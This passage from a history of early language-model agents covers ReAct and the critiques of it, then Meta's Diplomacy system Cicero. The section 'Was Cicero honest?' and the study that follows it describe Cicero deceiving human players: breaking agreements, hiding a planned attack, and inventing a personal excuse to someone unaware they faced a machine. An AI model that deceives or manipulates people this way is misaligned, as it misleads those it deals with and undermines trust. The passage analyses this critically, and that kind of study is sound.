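The first version of LangChain offered a common way to call different language models. It also provided "chains", which were sequences of steps that the programmer fixed in advance. A chain might put a user's question into a prompt, send it to a model and pass the output to another program. A fixed chain is not an agent in the sense used here, because the model does not choose what happens next. According to LangChain's *Announcing our $10M seed round led by Benchmark* (2023), six months after the first release the package included six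 general types of agent, which the company described as "dynamic chains" whose steps a language model picks as it goes. The announcement lists ReAct, a paper from October 2022, among the research that had shown developers what combining language models with other programs could do.

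## ReAct: reasoning and acting in one prompt (October 2022)

natbot's prompt asked GPT-3 for commands and nothing else. If choosing the right command took some working out, the model had nowhere to write the working down. Chain of thought had the opposite limitation, because the model could reason at length but could not look anything up. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put reasoning and commands into the same prompt. Shunyu Yao, of Princeton University, did the work as an intern at Google, and the name combines "reasoning" and "acting".

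### Thoughts as a kind of action

Yao and colleagues start from a standard description of an agent. At step t, the agent has a context, which is the record of its observations (o) and actions (a) so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

It chooses its next action from a set A of allowed actions, and π(aₜ | cₜ) is the probability of each choice given that context. For the train to Leeds, A might contain searching, clicking and typing. ReAct enlarges this set with L, the set of all possible pieces of text:

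Â = A ∪ L

An action taken from L is called a thought. The wrapper does not execute thoughts, so they change nothing outside the model and bring back no new information. They only make the context longer:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought)

The model then predicts its next action from a context that includes the thought. This helps when choosing the right action takes several steps of inference from the record, which a model without thoughts has to make all at once while predicting the command. In a household game described below, a model without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that did not contain one. A thought such as "the shaker is not here, so I should try the cabinets" would have added that conclusion to the context for its next action.

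Because L is unlimited, a system learning from scratch would struggle to learn which thoughts are useful. The researchers therefore used a model that had already learned from human writing. Their main results, like SayCan's, came from the full-sized PaLM, whose weights they left unchanged. The prompt held one to six worked examples, depending on the test. To make each example, a person solved a task and typed their thoughts between the actions. PaLM picked up ReAct's format from these few examples, whereas WebGPT had learned its commands from thousands of demonstrations.

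### One question, step by step

For factual questions, the wrapper accepted three commands. `search[entity]` returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or five similar names if there was no such page. `lookup[string]` returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string, and `finish[answer]` ended the task.

One of the human-written worked examples in the prompt starts with a question about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The first thought is to find the area and then its elevation. `search[Colorado orogeny]` returns a sentence about an episode of mountain building. The next thought is that this sentence does not mention the eastern sector, and `lookup[eastern sector]` then shows that the sector extends into the High Plains.

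`search[High Plains]` then fails because the name refers to two regions. The next thought is to try the American one. `search[High Plains (United States)]` gives a rise from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the last thought identifies this as the answer. Without the thoughts, the same example is just a series of commands with no stated reasons. The researchers used such stripped examples to test acting alone, which they said loosely resembled how WebGPT worked.

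ReAct deliberately used a weak search command. The command found pages mostly by exact name and was much worse than the best retrieval software of the time, so the model had to reason about what to look up.

### Answering questions

The researchers used two datasets. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the recorded one. FEVER has claims that the model must label as supported, refuted or impossible to decide from Wikipedia.

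| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no reasoning or search | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Majority vote of 21 chains of thought | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Acting alone | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, with the majority vote as fallback | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, with ReAct as fallback | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| Best system trained for the test | 67.5% | 89.5% |

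On HotpotQA, PaLM did slightly worse using ReAct with access to Wikipedia than answering from memory. On FEVER, it did better with ReAct than from memory. True and false claims in FEVER may differ by a small detail that the model is unlikely to have memorised. On both tests, ReAct scored about two percentage points higher than acting without written reasoning.

The best results came from combining ReAct with a majority vote over several chains of thought. In one combination, the wrapper used the majority vote if ReAct had no answer after seven steps (five on FEVER). In the other, it used ReAct if fewer than half of the chains agreed, a sign that the model's memory was unreliable on that question. But the majority vote alone scored nearly as high as the best combination on HotpotQA, and systems trained for the tests scored much higher than any of these methods.

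To find out why ReAct and chain of thought failed, Yao and colleagues sampled 50 right and 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each and labelled them by hand. Made-up facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% of chain of thought's. ReAct's reasoning errors included cases where the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering.

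The remaining 29% of ReAct's failures were correct answers worded differently from the recorded one, so the scores understate how often the model was right. ReAct invented something in 6% of its correct answers, compared with 14% for chain of thought. The researchers suspected that the loops came partly from always choosing the most probable next token.

The researchers also fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct runs that had ended in the right answer, much as TALM had learned from its own successful tool calls. Before this training, ReAct was the worst of the four basic methods on the smaller models, which had trouble learning both reasoning and acting from a prompt. Fine-tuning took longer than prompting, but afterwards ReAct was the best of the four, and the fine-tuned model with 62 billion weights beat every prompting method on the full-sized PaLM.

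### ALFWorld and WebShop

The other two tests require the model to complete tasks, whereas on the question-answering tests it can score well by using what it already knows. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. The player types commands such as `go to coffeetable 1` or `take paper 2` to complete one of six types of task, such as heating food and putting it somewhere. A house can have more than 50 locations, and even an expert may need more than 50 steps. Much of the difficulty is guessing where household objects are likely to be, which a language model can do from general knowledge.

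WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, mostly described in the sellers' untidy wording. The agent receives a request, such as one for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. It searches, opens product pages, selects options and buys a product. The attempt succeeds only if the product meets every requirement.

In these tests the researchers left the timing of thoughts to the model, since writing one before each of 50 moves would have been wasteful. For ALFWorld, they wrote out three solved games for each type of task. Each prompt contained two of the three games for the type being tested, and the possible pairs and orders gave six prompts per type. They ran each of 134 new games with all six prompts for its type.

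| Method on ALFWorld | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, six prompts | 57% | 71% |
| Imitation of Inner Monologue, six prompts | 48% | 53% |
| Acting alone, six prompts | about 35% | 45% |
| BUTLER, eight trials | not reported | 37% |

BUTLER, an earlier agent, learned by imitating 100,000 expert games for each type of task. The average for acting alone is estimated from the researchers' statement that ReAct's relative gain over it averaged 62%.

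The abstract reports the gap between 71% and 37%. Both figures are the best of several trials, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the researchers chose the best prompt by its score on the same games they reported, so 71% overestimates what someone writing a single prompt should expect. The average of 57% is a better guide. ReAct's lead over the Inner Monologue imitation also shrinks from 18 points to 9 when averages replace best results. That imitation was a restricted prompt that allowed thoughts about the current goal and subgoal, but not about where an object might be or whether a subgoal was complete.

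Yao and colleagues called ReAct robust to the choice of prompt because even its worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best result for acting alone. The ranking did hold, but the success rate was far from robust, varying by 23 points depending only on which two of three similar examples the prompt contained and in what order. BUTLER was also not the strongest available baseline. In a footnote, the researchers say they left out a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 3,553 games, which had done much better, because it had trained on all the task types together.

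The WebShop result needs less adjustment. With one worked example, ReAct bought a fully suitable product for 40% of 500 instructions, compared with 30.1% for acting without reasoning. An agent trained on 1,012 human shopping sessions succeeded on 29.1%, and further training by RL did not improve it. Human experts, who looked at more products and reworded their searches more often, succeeded 59.6% of the time.

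GPT-3 gave similar results without any new examples, scoring 78.4% on ALFWorld and 35.8% on WebShop, according to *ReAct Prompting*, the researchers' code page. For ALFWorld, the researchers reused the prompts that had worked best with PaLM, so the advantage of those prompts was not only luck with one model. They did not report how GPT-3 did at acting alone.

These tests could not harm anyone because the agent could not edit Wikipedia or spend real money. Yao and colleagues warned that connecting a language model to a wider range of actions could be dangerous.

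The ReAct paper also presented thoughts as a way for people to keep control of an agent. In one ALFWorld game, the model failed after writing a thought containing a false statement. When a person deleted that sentence and added a hint to a later thought, the model changed course and completed the task. This is a single example, and the method works only to the extent that a model's thoughts determine what it does next.

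### The brittleness critique

Three researchers at Arizona State University doubted that the thoughts caused ReAct's success. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, published in May 2024, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) altered the original ALFWorld prompts in one respect at a time. They reasoned that if the thoughts were responsible, damaging them should worsen the results.

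Some of their changes affected the position or content of the thoughts. One version gathered all the thoughts in an example into a single plan at the start. Another replaced them with a placebo, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step." A third added invalid actions to the examples, and the game's reply that nothing had happened.

Other changes left the thoughts unchanged but made the examples less like the task. The researchers replaced object names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", while the game kept the original names. They also took one or both examples from a different type of task, although all six types share most of their actions.

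| ALFWorld success rate | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct as published | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| Thoughts gathered at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Invalid actions added | 43.3% | 47% | 50% | 53.3% |
| Synonyms in the examples | 1.6% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 50% |
| One example from another task type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60% |
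| Both examples from another task type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

The last row is the most important. Every model's success rate fell to 6.6% or less when neither example matched the type of task. GPT-3.5-Instruct also fell from 52% to 9% on placing two objects when its examples showed how to place one, though a person would just repeat the steps for one object. Verma and colleagues attributed the models' success to the similarity between the examples and the task. In their view, the models were retrieving and adapting a solution from the prompt and showed no general ability to reason.

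The critique's evidence against the thoughts is weaker than its evidence about the examples. When the thoughts are gathered at the start, the model still writes a plan before it acts, so the improvement suggests only that thoughts need not be spread through the game. ALFWorld suits an early plan because the house does not change by itself. The critique did not test question answering, as in the Colorado example, where nobody could have planned to search for the High Plains before the second observation. The placebo also cut Claude Opus's success rate almost in half, so the content of the thoughts seems to have mattered for that model. GPT-4 and Claude Opus each played only 60 games, which leaves a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

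The journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added a comparison missing from the first version, between ReAct and acting without thoughts. A newer version of GPT-4 succeeded in 70% of games without thoughts and 26.7% with ReAct. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did better without thoughts, while GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude Opus did better with them.

One printed run shows how thoughts can hurt the agent's performance. The agent had found a pencil and only needed to put it on a shelf. It then wrote that the first shelf was empty, "so I need to find another shelf". The second shelf had a mug on it, so the agent went looking for an empty one. With a single plan at the start, it completed the same task.

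The new version also covered WebShop, where no model exceeded 9% with any prompt, compared with 40% in the original. Bhambri and colleagues could not obtain the original 500 instructions and drew their own, which they suggested made their examples less similar to the tasks. This explanation is not very convincing, because the original prompt also used only one example for 500 varied instructions. Such a large drop for every model may well have come from some difference in the set-up.

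The evidence of a set-up problem is clearer on ALFWorld. GPT-4o, a newer model, scored zero there with every prompt because it surrounded its commands with explanations that the wrapper could not parse. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more tolerant wrapper, so that all the models would face the same conditions. As a result, their scores partly measure whether a model's output format suits a wrapper built for PaLM and GPT-3. This may also be why GPT-4 did so much worse with ReAct than the older PaLM had.

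### Later tests

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), who cite the critique in *ReflAct*, ran GPT-4o on the same 134 ALFWorld games with their own instructions. It succeeded in 76.1% of games without thoughts and 85.1% with ReAct. The other three models they tested also did better with ReAct, by 7 to 28 points. They were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to favor ReAct. Jovan Cvijanović reran the original experiments with GPT-3.5-Turbo and also found that thoughts helped on ALFWorld, where average success was 59% with them and 43% without. Bhambri and colleagues had found the reverse for a model of the same name. One person's rerun is weak evidence, but it is another sign that details of the set-up can decide the result.

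Kim and colleagues also tested whether thoughts influence actions. They stopped a small Llama model just after it had opened a microwave to heat an apple, and inserted different thoughts. A relevant thought made the right action more likely, while a mistaken one about cooling the apple or an irrelevant one about having eaten a hotdog made wrong actions more likely. Thoughts can therefore cause failures as well as prevent them. With both GPT-4o and the small Llama model, the agent lost some games only when it wrote thoughts.

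They also agree with the critics on another point, since a single plan at the start did as well as ReAct or slightly better on ALFWorld with all four models. Reasoning therefore does not have to alternate with action in this game, but the broader claim that written reasoning helps an agent has held up for most models, provided the wrapper suits them.

The critics' finding about examples also holds, though it is not specific to ReAct. When Verma and colleagues put the thoughts at the start and took both examples from another type of task, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score still fell from 46.6% to 10.4%. They also tried a prompt with one example of every type, and the three models whose input limits allowed it did about as well as before. That is an easy fix for a game with six types of task, but not for an assistant that may receive any request. For new tasks, *ReAct Prompting* refers readers to LangChain's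 "zero-shot" ReAct agent, which gives the model descriptions of its tools instead of worked solutions and so depends on how well the model follows instructions.

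## Cicero: a language model steered by a planner (November 2022)

Cicero, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, used a separate planning program to choose moves and a language model to write the messages that went with them. In ReAct, by contrast, the language model chose every action. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

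In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets in Europe, starting in 1901, and whoever controls 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins outright. Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their orders simultaneously. Equal forces block each other, so to advance, a player usually needs support from another player's units. Players can promise this support but don't have to give it.

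Programs had mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves. This works less well in a game that depends on allies, because a program trained only against copies of itself can learn to play in ways that human allies don't expect. Meta's researchers had already seen this in Diplomacy without conversation, where their self-play program was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in games with several people.

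### From the board to a message

Cicero's training data covered 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. About a third of these included conversation, with nearly 13 million messages in all. The dialogue model, which wrote Cicero's messages, had 2.7 billion weights, about 1/65 as many as GPT-3. Meta trained it on internet text and then fine-tuned it on the players' messages.

At the start of each turn, another network, trained by behaviour cloning, used the board and Cicero's conversations to estimate how likely a human player would be to give each set of orders. False messages could easily mislead this imitation model. In one position it gave a 94% probability that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the model gave Belgium a probability of 85%. Brown, Dinan and colleagues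 (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, suggest that in human games such thanks tend to appear only after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat them as a sign of one.

The planner corrected the forecast with a method called piKL, which assumes that each player seeks a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. For player i, it maximises:

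Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, meaning the probability of each set of orders the player might give, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of the other six. The term uᵢ is the player's expected score, as estimated by a network that had learned from self-play without any conversation. The imitation model supplies τᵢ, the human-like policy. The last term is a penalty for departing from it:

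D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × log [ π(a) / τ(a) ]

The sum runs over every set of orders a. Like the penalty in WebGPT's reinforcement learning, it grows when π favours orders that people would rarely give.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the other players' policies fixed, the best compromise is:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp( Q(a) / λ )

where Q(a) is the expected score from orders a. In an invented example, the imitation model gives an attack a probability of 20% and a retreat 80%, and the attack would gain an extra 0.02 of the game's total score of 1. If λ is 0.1, the predicted probability of the attack rises only to 23%. If λ is 0.01, it rises to 65%. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) had found that in Diplomacy without conversation, a λ of 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and scored much higher.

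Each player's best policy depends on everyone else's, so Cicero repeated the calculation 256 times for each opponent. It drew λ from a wide range to account for both players who follow convention and players who take any advantage they can get.

Bakhtin and colleagues show how conversation changed Cicero's forecast in one game. Cicero, playing France, had proposed to England that they stop fighting. If England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that the English fleet would leave the Channel, and it withdrew its own. If England sent a hostile reply, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and attacked Edinburgh. If England agreed only on condition that France also pull its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies where they were.

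To choose its own orders, Cicero picked the set with the highest value of:

expected score + 0.003 × log τ(a)

Because the factor is so small, Cicero played mainly for points. Its own messages could change its choice only when two options were nearly equal in value.

The chosen orders then became part of an "intent", which also included orders for the person Cicero was writing to. The planner selected the orders that were best for Cicero from those this person was reasonably likely to give. The dialogue model received the intent, the board and the conversation so far, and wrote a message to match the intent. In one example, Cicero played England. When the plan was to land an army in Belgium, the model wrote to France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" When the plan was to help France take Belgium, it offered support.

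To teach the model this, Meta needed an intent for every message in the training data, but players do not record their plans. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict what the sender and the recipient would do if the conversation ended with that message. They removed the 5% of turns on which players had most probably lied from this second model's training data, identifying them by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the next turn. Experts checked the dialogue model's messages in 126 situations. With intents, 93% of messages were consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the model received only the board and the conversation.

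Cicero discarded many of the messages the model wrote. Sixteen classifiers screened the messages for nonsense and rejected 53% of them in the live games. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely, and in a test it caught 65% of those that contradicted the plan. A third filter estimated how each message would change the recipient's orders, and dropped the messages that would hurt Cicero most. Without this filter, Cicero might have told a player about an attack it was about to make on them.

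Cicero replanned whenever it sent or received a message, and it submitted its latest orders at the end of the turn. The planner chose those orders, so Cicero's pursuit of victory came from the planner rather than the dialogue model that wrote its messages.

With this division of labour, a small language model did not have to learn strategy, and the developers could read the plan as a list of orders. But the approach depends on features that Diplomacy has and most tasks lack, such as exact rules, a numerical score and a simulation for practice that needs little compute. The intents also covered only moves, so they could not direct the dialogue model to ask a useful question, explain a decision or reveal information at a good moment.

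### Forty games against people

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league, where it faced 82 people. Players had five minutes to negotiate on each turn, and the games stopped at the end of the game year 1908. The seven players in each game then split the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held, so the average share was 14.3%. Cicero averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

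The comparison with the average opponent makes Cicero look somewhat stronger than it was, because many of the 82 opponents played only once and 14 of them scored nothing. Cicero's rank among regular players is more informative. It came second of the 19 participants who played at least five games, behind someone who averaged 35% over 11 games.

The players did not know that they were facing a machine. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but Meta did not say which games were involved, because some players in an earlier experiment without conversation had tried to identify the program in order to attack it. The researchers told everyone afterwards. One player had mentioned in a chat after a game that an account might be a bot, but nobody suggested this during play. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short turns helped Cicero go undetected, since people in a hurry also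 make mistakes and have little time to examine other people's.

Brown and colleagues also ran simulated games to test which parts of Cicero mattered. A program that only imitated human play averaged 4.5% against six copies of Cicero. A version of Cicero that neither sent nor used messages averaged 10.5%, so planning contributed more than conversation did. Conversation still helped Cicero coordinate with people. In the league games, the orders it planned before talking included about 2.1 supported moves per game that matched the other player's move, compared with 2.6 in its final orders and 3.5 for the human players.

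### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further on Twitter, writing that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind", as quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy*.

The team had practical reasons to aim for honesty. Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* reports that early versions that deceived more openly did badly. According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, team member Adam Lerer said they abandoned deception because Cicero was poor at estimating how much a lie would harm later cooperation.

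Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disputed that the effort had succeeded. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, a definition that does not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals of its own. In the game transcripts they found several cases that Meta's paper had not reported:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack.
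- Also as France, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the other player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a ten-minute breakdown, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues call the first case premeditated. In their view, Cicero cannot simply have changed its plan, because it had arranged the attack with Germany before it offered England any help. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay, points out that each message could still have matched the plan when Cicero sent it, if the plan changed between messages. The essay's author finds this standard of honesty absurd because a rule that holds for only a few seconds protects nobody.

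A rapid change of plan is more plausible for Cicero than for a person because Cicero planned afresh after every message. It also considered the effect of its messages only on the current turn, so it could not have built a false alliance over several turns to exploit later. The order of the messages alone cannot show what Cicero planned when it sent each one, so the transcript is not enough to justify the word "premeditated".

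But the defence that Cicero merely changed its mind also has a weakness. Apart from any effect on the expected score, a promise influenced Cicero's final orders only through the term 0.003 × log τ(a). If the conversation made the imitation model rate the promised orders ten times as likely as an attack, this term would favour keeping the promise by only about 0.007. Cicero would therefore attack whenever it expected to gain more than about 0.7% of the game's total score by doing so.

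The filters also favoured messages that influenced other players to Cicero's advantage. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare Diplomacy to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play rock. In an example of this from Meta's paper, England planned to land an army in Norway and send a fleet into the Barents Sea against Russia. The dialogue model generated a message to Germany that described both moves, but its message to Russia only asked whether Russia would mind an army in Norway. That message contained nothing false, but it omitted the fleet, which Russia most needed to know about.

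Gwern, who argued in an essay that tool AIs tend to become agents, made a similar point about Cicero. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes him as calling honesty "a system-level property, not a part-level property". A planner can keep choosing positions from which it will benefit from betraying another player, even if every message is accurate when the dialogue model writes it.

The girlfriend message probably had a different cause. Intents covered only moves, so the planner is unlikely to have caused the excuse. People chat about their lives during games, and the dialogue model had learned to do the same. Brown and colleagues knew that the model invented personal details and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The excuse was still false, and Cicero sent it to someone who did not know they were playing a machine.

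In December 2022, before Park and colleagues published their findings, Meta's researchers answered questions on Reddit about lying. Posting as MetaAI_Official, they wrote that Cicero did not always follow through on what it had discussed, because it might change its mind, but that it did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. When the criticism received wide attention in 2024, Meta emphasised that it had trained the models solely to play Diplomacy (The Washington Times, 2024). That is relevant to how dangerous Cicero was outside the game, but it doesn't address whether Cicero was honest when playing.

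Under Park and colleagues' definition, Cicero deceived people. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) agrees, because it judges deception by what a system leads others to accept rather than by what its designers intended. It adds that a review before the project began would not have flagged the risk, because the researchers were trying to build an honest system.

### Measuring strategy and talk separately

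In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often Cicero deceived people and whether deception was why it won, neither of which a handful of transcripts can show. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each, and copies of Cicero played the remaining powers. This time the players knew that machines were taking part.

A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Cicero held 99 of the 168 places, so equally skilled players would have produced about 14 Cicero wins. The researchers take the 20 wins as a strong sign of superhuman strategy, but the supply centres are better evidence. On average, Cicero finished with more centres than the human players in all seven roles, although its lead ranged from 0.2 centres as Italy to 6.9 as Austria.

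To study the conversations, the researchers trained a program to extract the moves that players discussed. People recorded their intended orders before negotiating, and the researchers took Cicero's from its planner. They counted a commitment as broken when a player announced a move and did not make it, and a persuasion as successful when a player adopted a suggested move that had not been in their original plan.

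| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero was thus about half as persuasive as people were with other people. The persuasion figures are fairly reliable, since about 81% of the cases the program flagged were correct, compared with only 51% for broken commitments. The program also missed betrayals of general agreements, such as a promise of alliance, which resemble some of the cases that Park and colleagues found. The results make it doubtful that Cicero lied more than human players, but they do not show that it was honest.

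The players, however, marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable, since they spotted only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another. By their own account, people also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with about 2% of their messages to other people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven could send messages. The most useful form of communication gained them only about 0.2 supply centres more than sending random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. Copies of Cicero may be harder to influence than people, so this test probably understates the value of talking. Still, both this test and Meta's own simulations suggest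 that most of Cicero's strength came from its moves. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of the researchers, likewise described Cicero as good at choosing moves but rarely convincing or duplicitous, and not very responsive to what others told it.

Cicero therefore probably did not win mainly by lying, although some press coverage in 2024 suggested it did. Deception may still have decided particular games, since one well-timed betrayal can gain a player several supply centres.

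### Language models at the Diplomacy board since Cicero

*DipLLM* (2025) tested whether a language model could choose the moves itself by fine-tuning one to play Diplomacy without conversation. In each test game, one program played against six copies of another, and the opponents included Cicero. *DipLLM*'s model averaged 23% of the score, well above the 14.3% that equal play would give. Fine-tuning had given the language model some of the strategic skill that Cicero kept in its planner, though the test left out negotiation and did not let any program search ahead, which Cicero normally relied on.

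Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, removed the fine-tuning as well. They wrote software that presents the board to ordinary language models, which negotiate and give orders in the full game. The larger models played best, and the smaller ones still played adequately. This ranking compares the models with one another, so it does not show how well they would play against Cicero or experienced people.

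A model that loses the full game may be bad at negotiating or bad at moving armies. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) separates these causes by first testing models such as OpenAI's o1 against passive opponents, with negotiation switched off.

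## How capable and how brittle these agents were by the end of 2022

Cicero's score in Diplomacy was indisputable because the game's rules determined it. The other systems of 2021 and 2022 did different tasks under different judges, and some faced much weaker competition than others, so their success rates can't be used to rank them.

| System and task | Length | Success | Comparison | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
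| WebGPT, forum questions | up to 100 browser actions in each of 64 attempts | preferred 56% of the time | answers by human demonstrators | paid contractors |
| SayCan, kitchen requests | 1 to more than 10 skills | 74% (mock kitchen), 60% (real) | 9% without a planner | two of three raters |
| DeepMind's screen agent, small web tasks | under ten seconds of human work | average score equal to people's | people | program |
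| ReAct, two-passage questions | up to 7 steps | 27% | 67.5%, best trained system | program, exact match |
| ReAct, household game | sometimes more than 50 steps | 57% on average, 71% with the best prompt | 37%, a trained agent's best | the game |
| ReAct, online shop | not reported | 40% | 59.6%, human experts | program |
| Cicero, Diplomacy | up to 8 game years | 25.8% of the score | 14.3%, an equal share | rules of the game |
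| ACT-1, everyday software | at least ten clicks by hand in one video | not reported | none | Adept chose the videos |

WebGPT, Cicero and DeepMind's screen agent matched or beat people, and each had learned from a large collection of human behaviour on its own task. The online shopping test was the only one in which a prompted model was compared with people, and ReAct bought a suitable product about two-thirds as often as the human experts did.

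### Why long tasks fail

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p however the others went, and one failure ruins the whole task. Then:

P(task succeeds) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 60% of ten-step tasks but only 8% of fifty-step ones. Cutting its error rate to 1% per step raises the fifty-step figure to 61%. A modest improvement in a model can therefore look sudden if people only test it on long tasks.

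Real steps are not independent, partly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent is 99% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 91% reliable on the rest. The average is still 95%, but the agent finishes about 31% of fifty-step tasks, nearly all from the easier half, instead of the 8% it would finish if it were 95% reliable on every task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, reports a similar split for GPT-5. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

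The formula also assumes that the agent cannot recover from a mistake. If the agent notices every failure, failures do no damage, and a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, one retry raises the chance of getting a step right from p to 1 − (1 − p)². For p = 0.95 that is 99.75%, which raises success on fifty steps from 8% to 88%. If the agent notices only half of its failures, success on fifty steps is about 26%. Detecting failures therefore helps a great deal, which is consistent with the gains Inner Monologue got from adding success reports to SayCan.

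A retry doesn't help if the model repeats its mistake, as ReAct often did. Yao and colleagues found that allowing more than seven steps on the two-passage questions did not improve the results. ReAct usually found the answer early if it found it at all, and only 0.84% of its correct runs used all seven steps. Retrying also can't undo some actions, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

Results from the household game can be used to roughly test the formula. Averaged over six prompts, ReAct succeeded in 65% of the games that required putting one object somewhere, but in only 24% of those that required two. If placing the second object had been independent of placing the first and equally likely to succeed, the two-object figure would have been about 42%. The second placement was probably harder, because the model had to find another object and keep track of which one it had already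 moved. Each type had only about 22 games on average, and some of the gap may come from the particular houses.

### SayCan's plans and SayCan's movements

Ahn and colleagues scored both SayCan's plans and the robot's execution of them, so bad plans can be separated from bad movements. Dividing the share of requests that the robot executed by the share it planned correctly gives 88% in the mock kitchen, 74% in the real one, and 64% for the 15 longest requests in either kitchen. If every successful run had a valid plan, these figures are the chances that the robot carried out a valid plan. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, since the raters judged the plan and the video of the run separately.

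SayCan needs eight skills to bring someone a drink and a snack, because it has to find, pick up, bring and put down each item. If 64% of such plans succeed, each skill works about 95% of the time. At that rate, a plan with twenty skills would succeed about a third of the time, even if the language model made no mistakes.

The 64% represents only seven successes out of eleven valid plans, so one more success would have made it 73%. Another pair of results shows how noisy the robot trials were. One group of 15 requests used everyday verbs, as in "throw away the apple", and another group spelled out much the same jobs, as in "pick up the apple and move it to the trash". In the real kitchen, SayCan planned 93% of each group correctly but executed 73% of the first and 47% of the second, although the robot had to make nearly the same movements.

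Success rates also varied widely between similar tasks. In the drawer tests, the robot hid a can of 7up in the drawer 83% of the time but restocked a can of Coke there only 17% of the time, though the two tasks require almost the same skills.

### Stacking blocks

Planning was a weak point as well as movement. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), which first appeared in June, tested planning without a robot. It came from the same Arizona State University group that later criticised ReAct.

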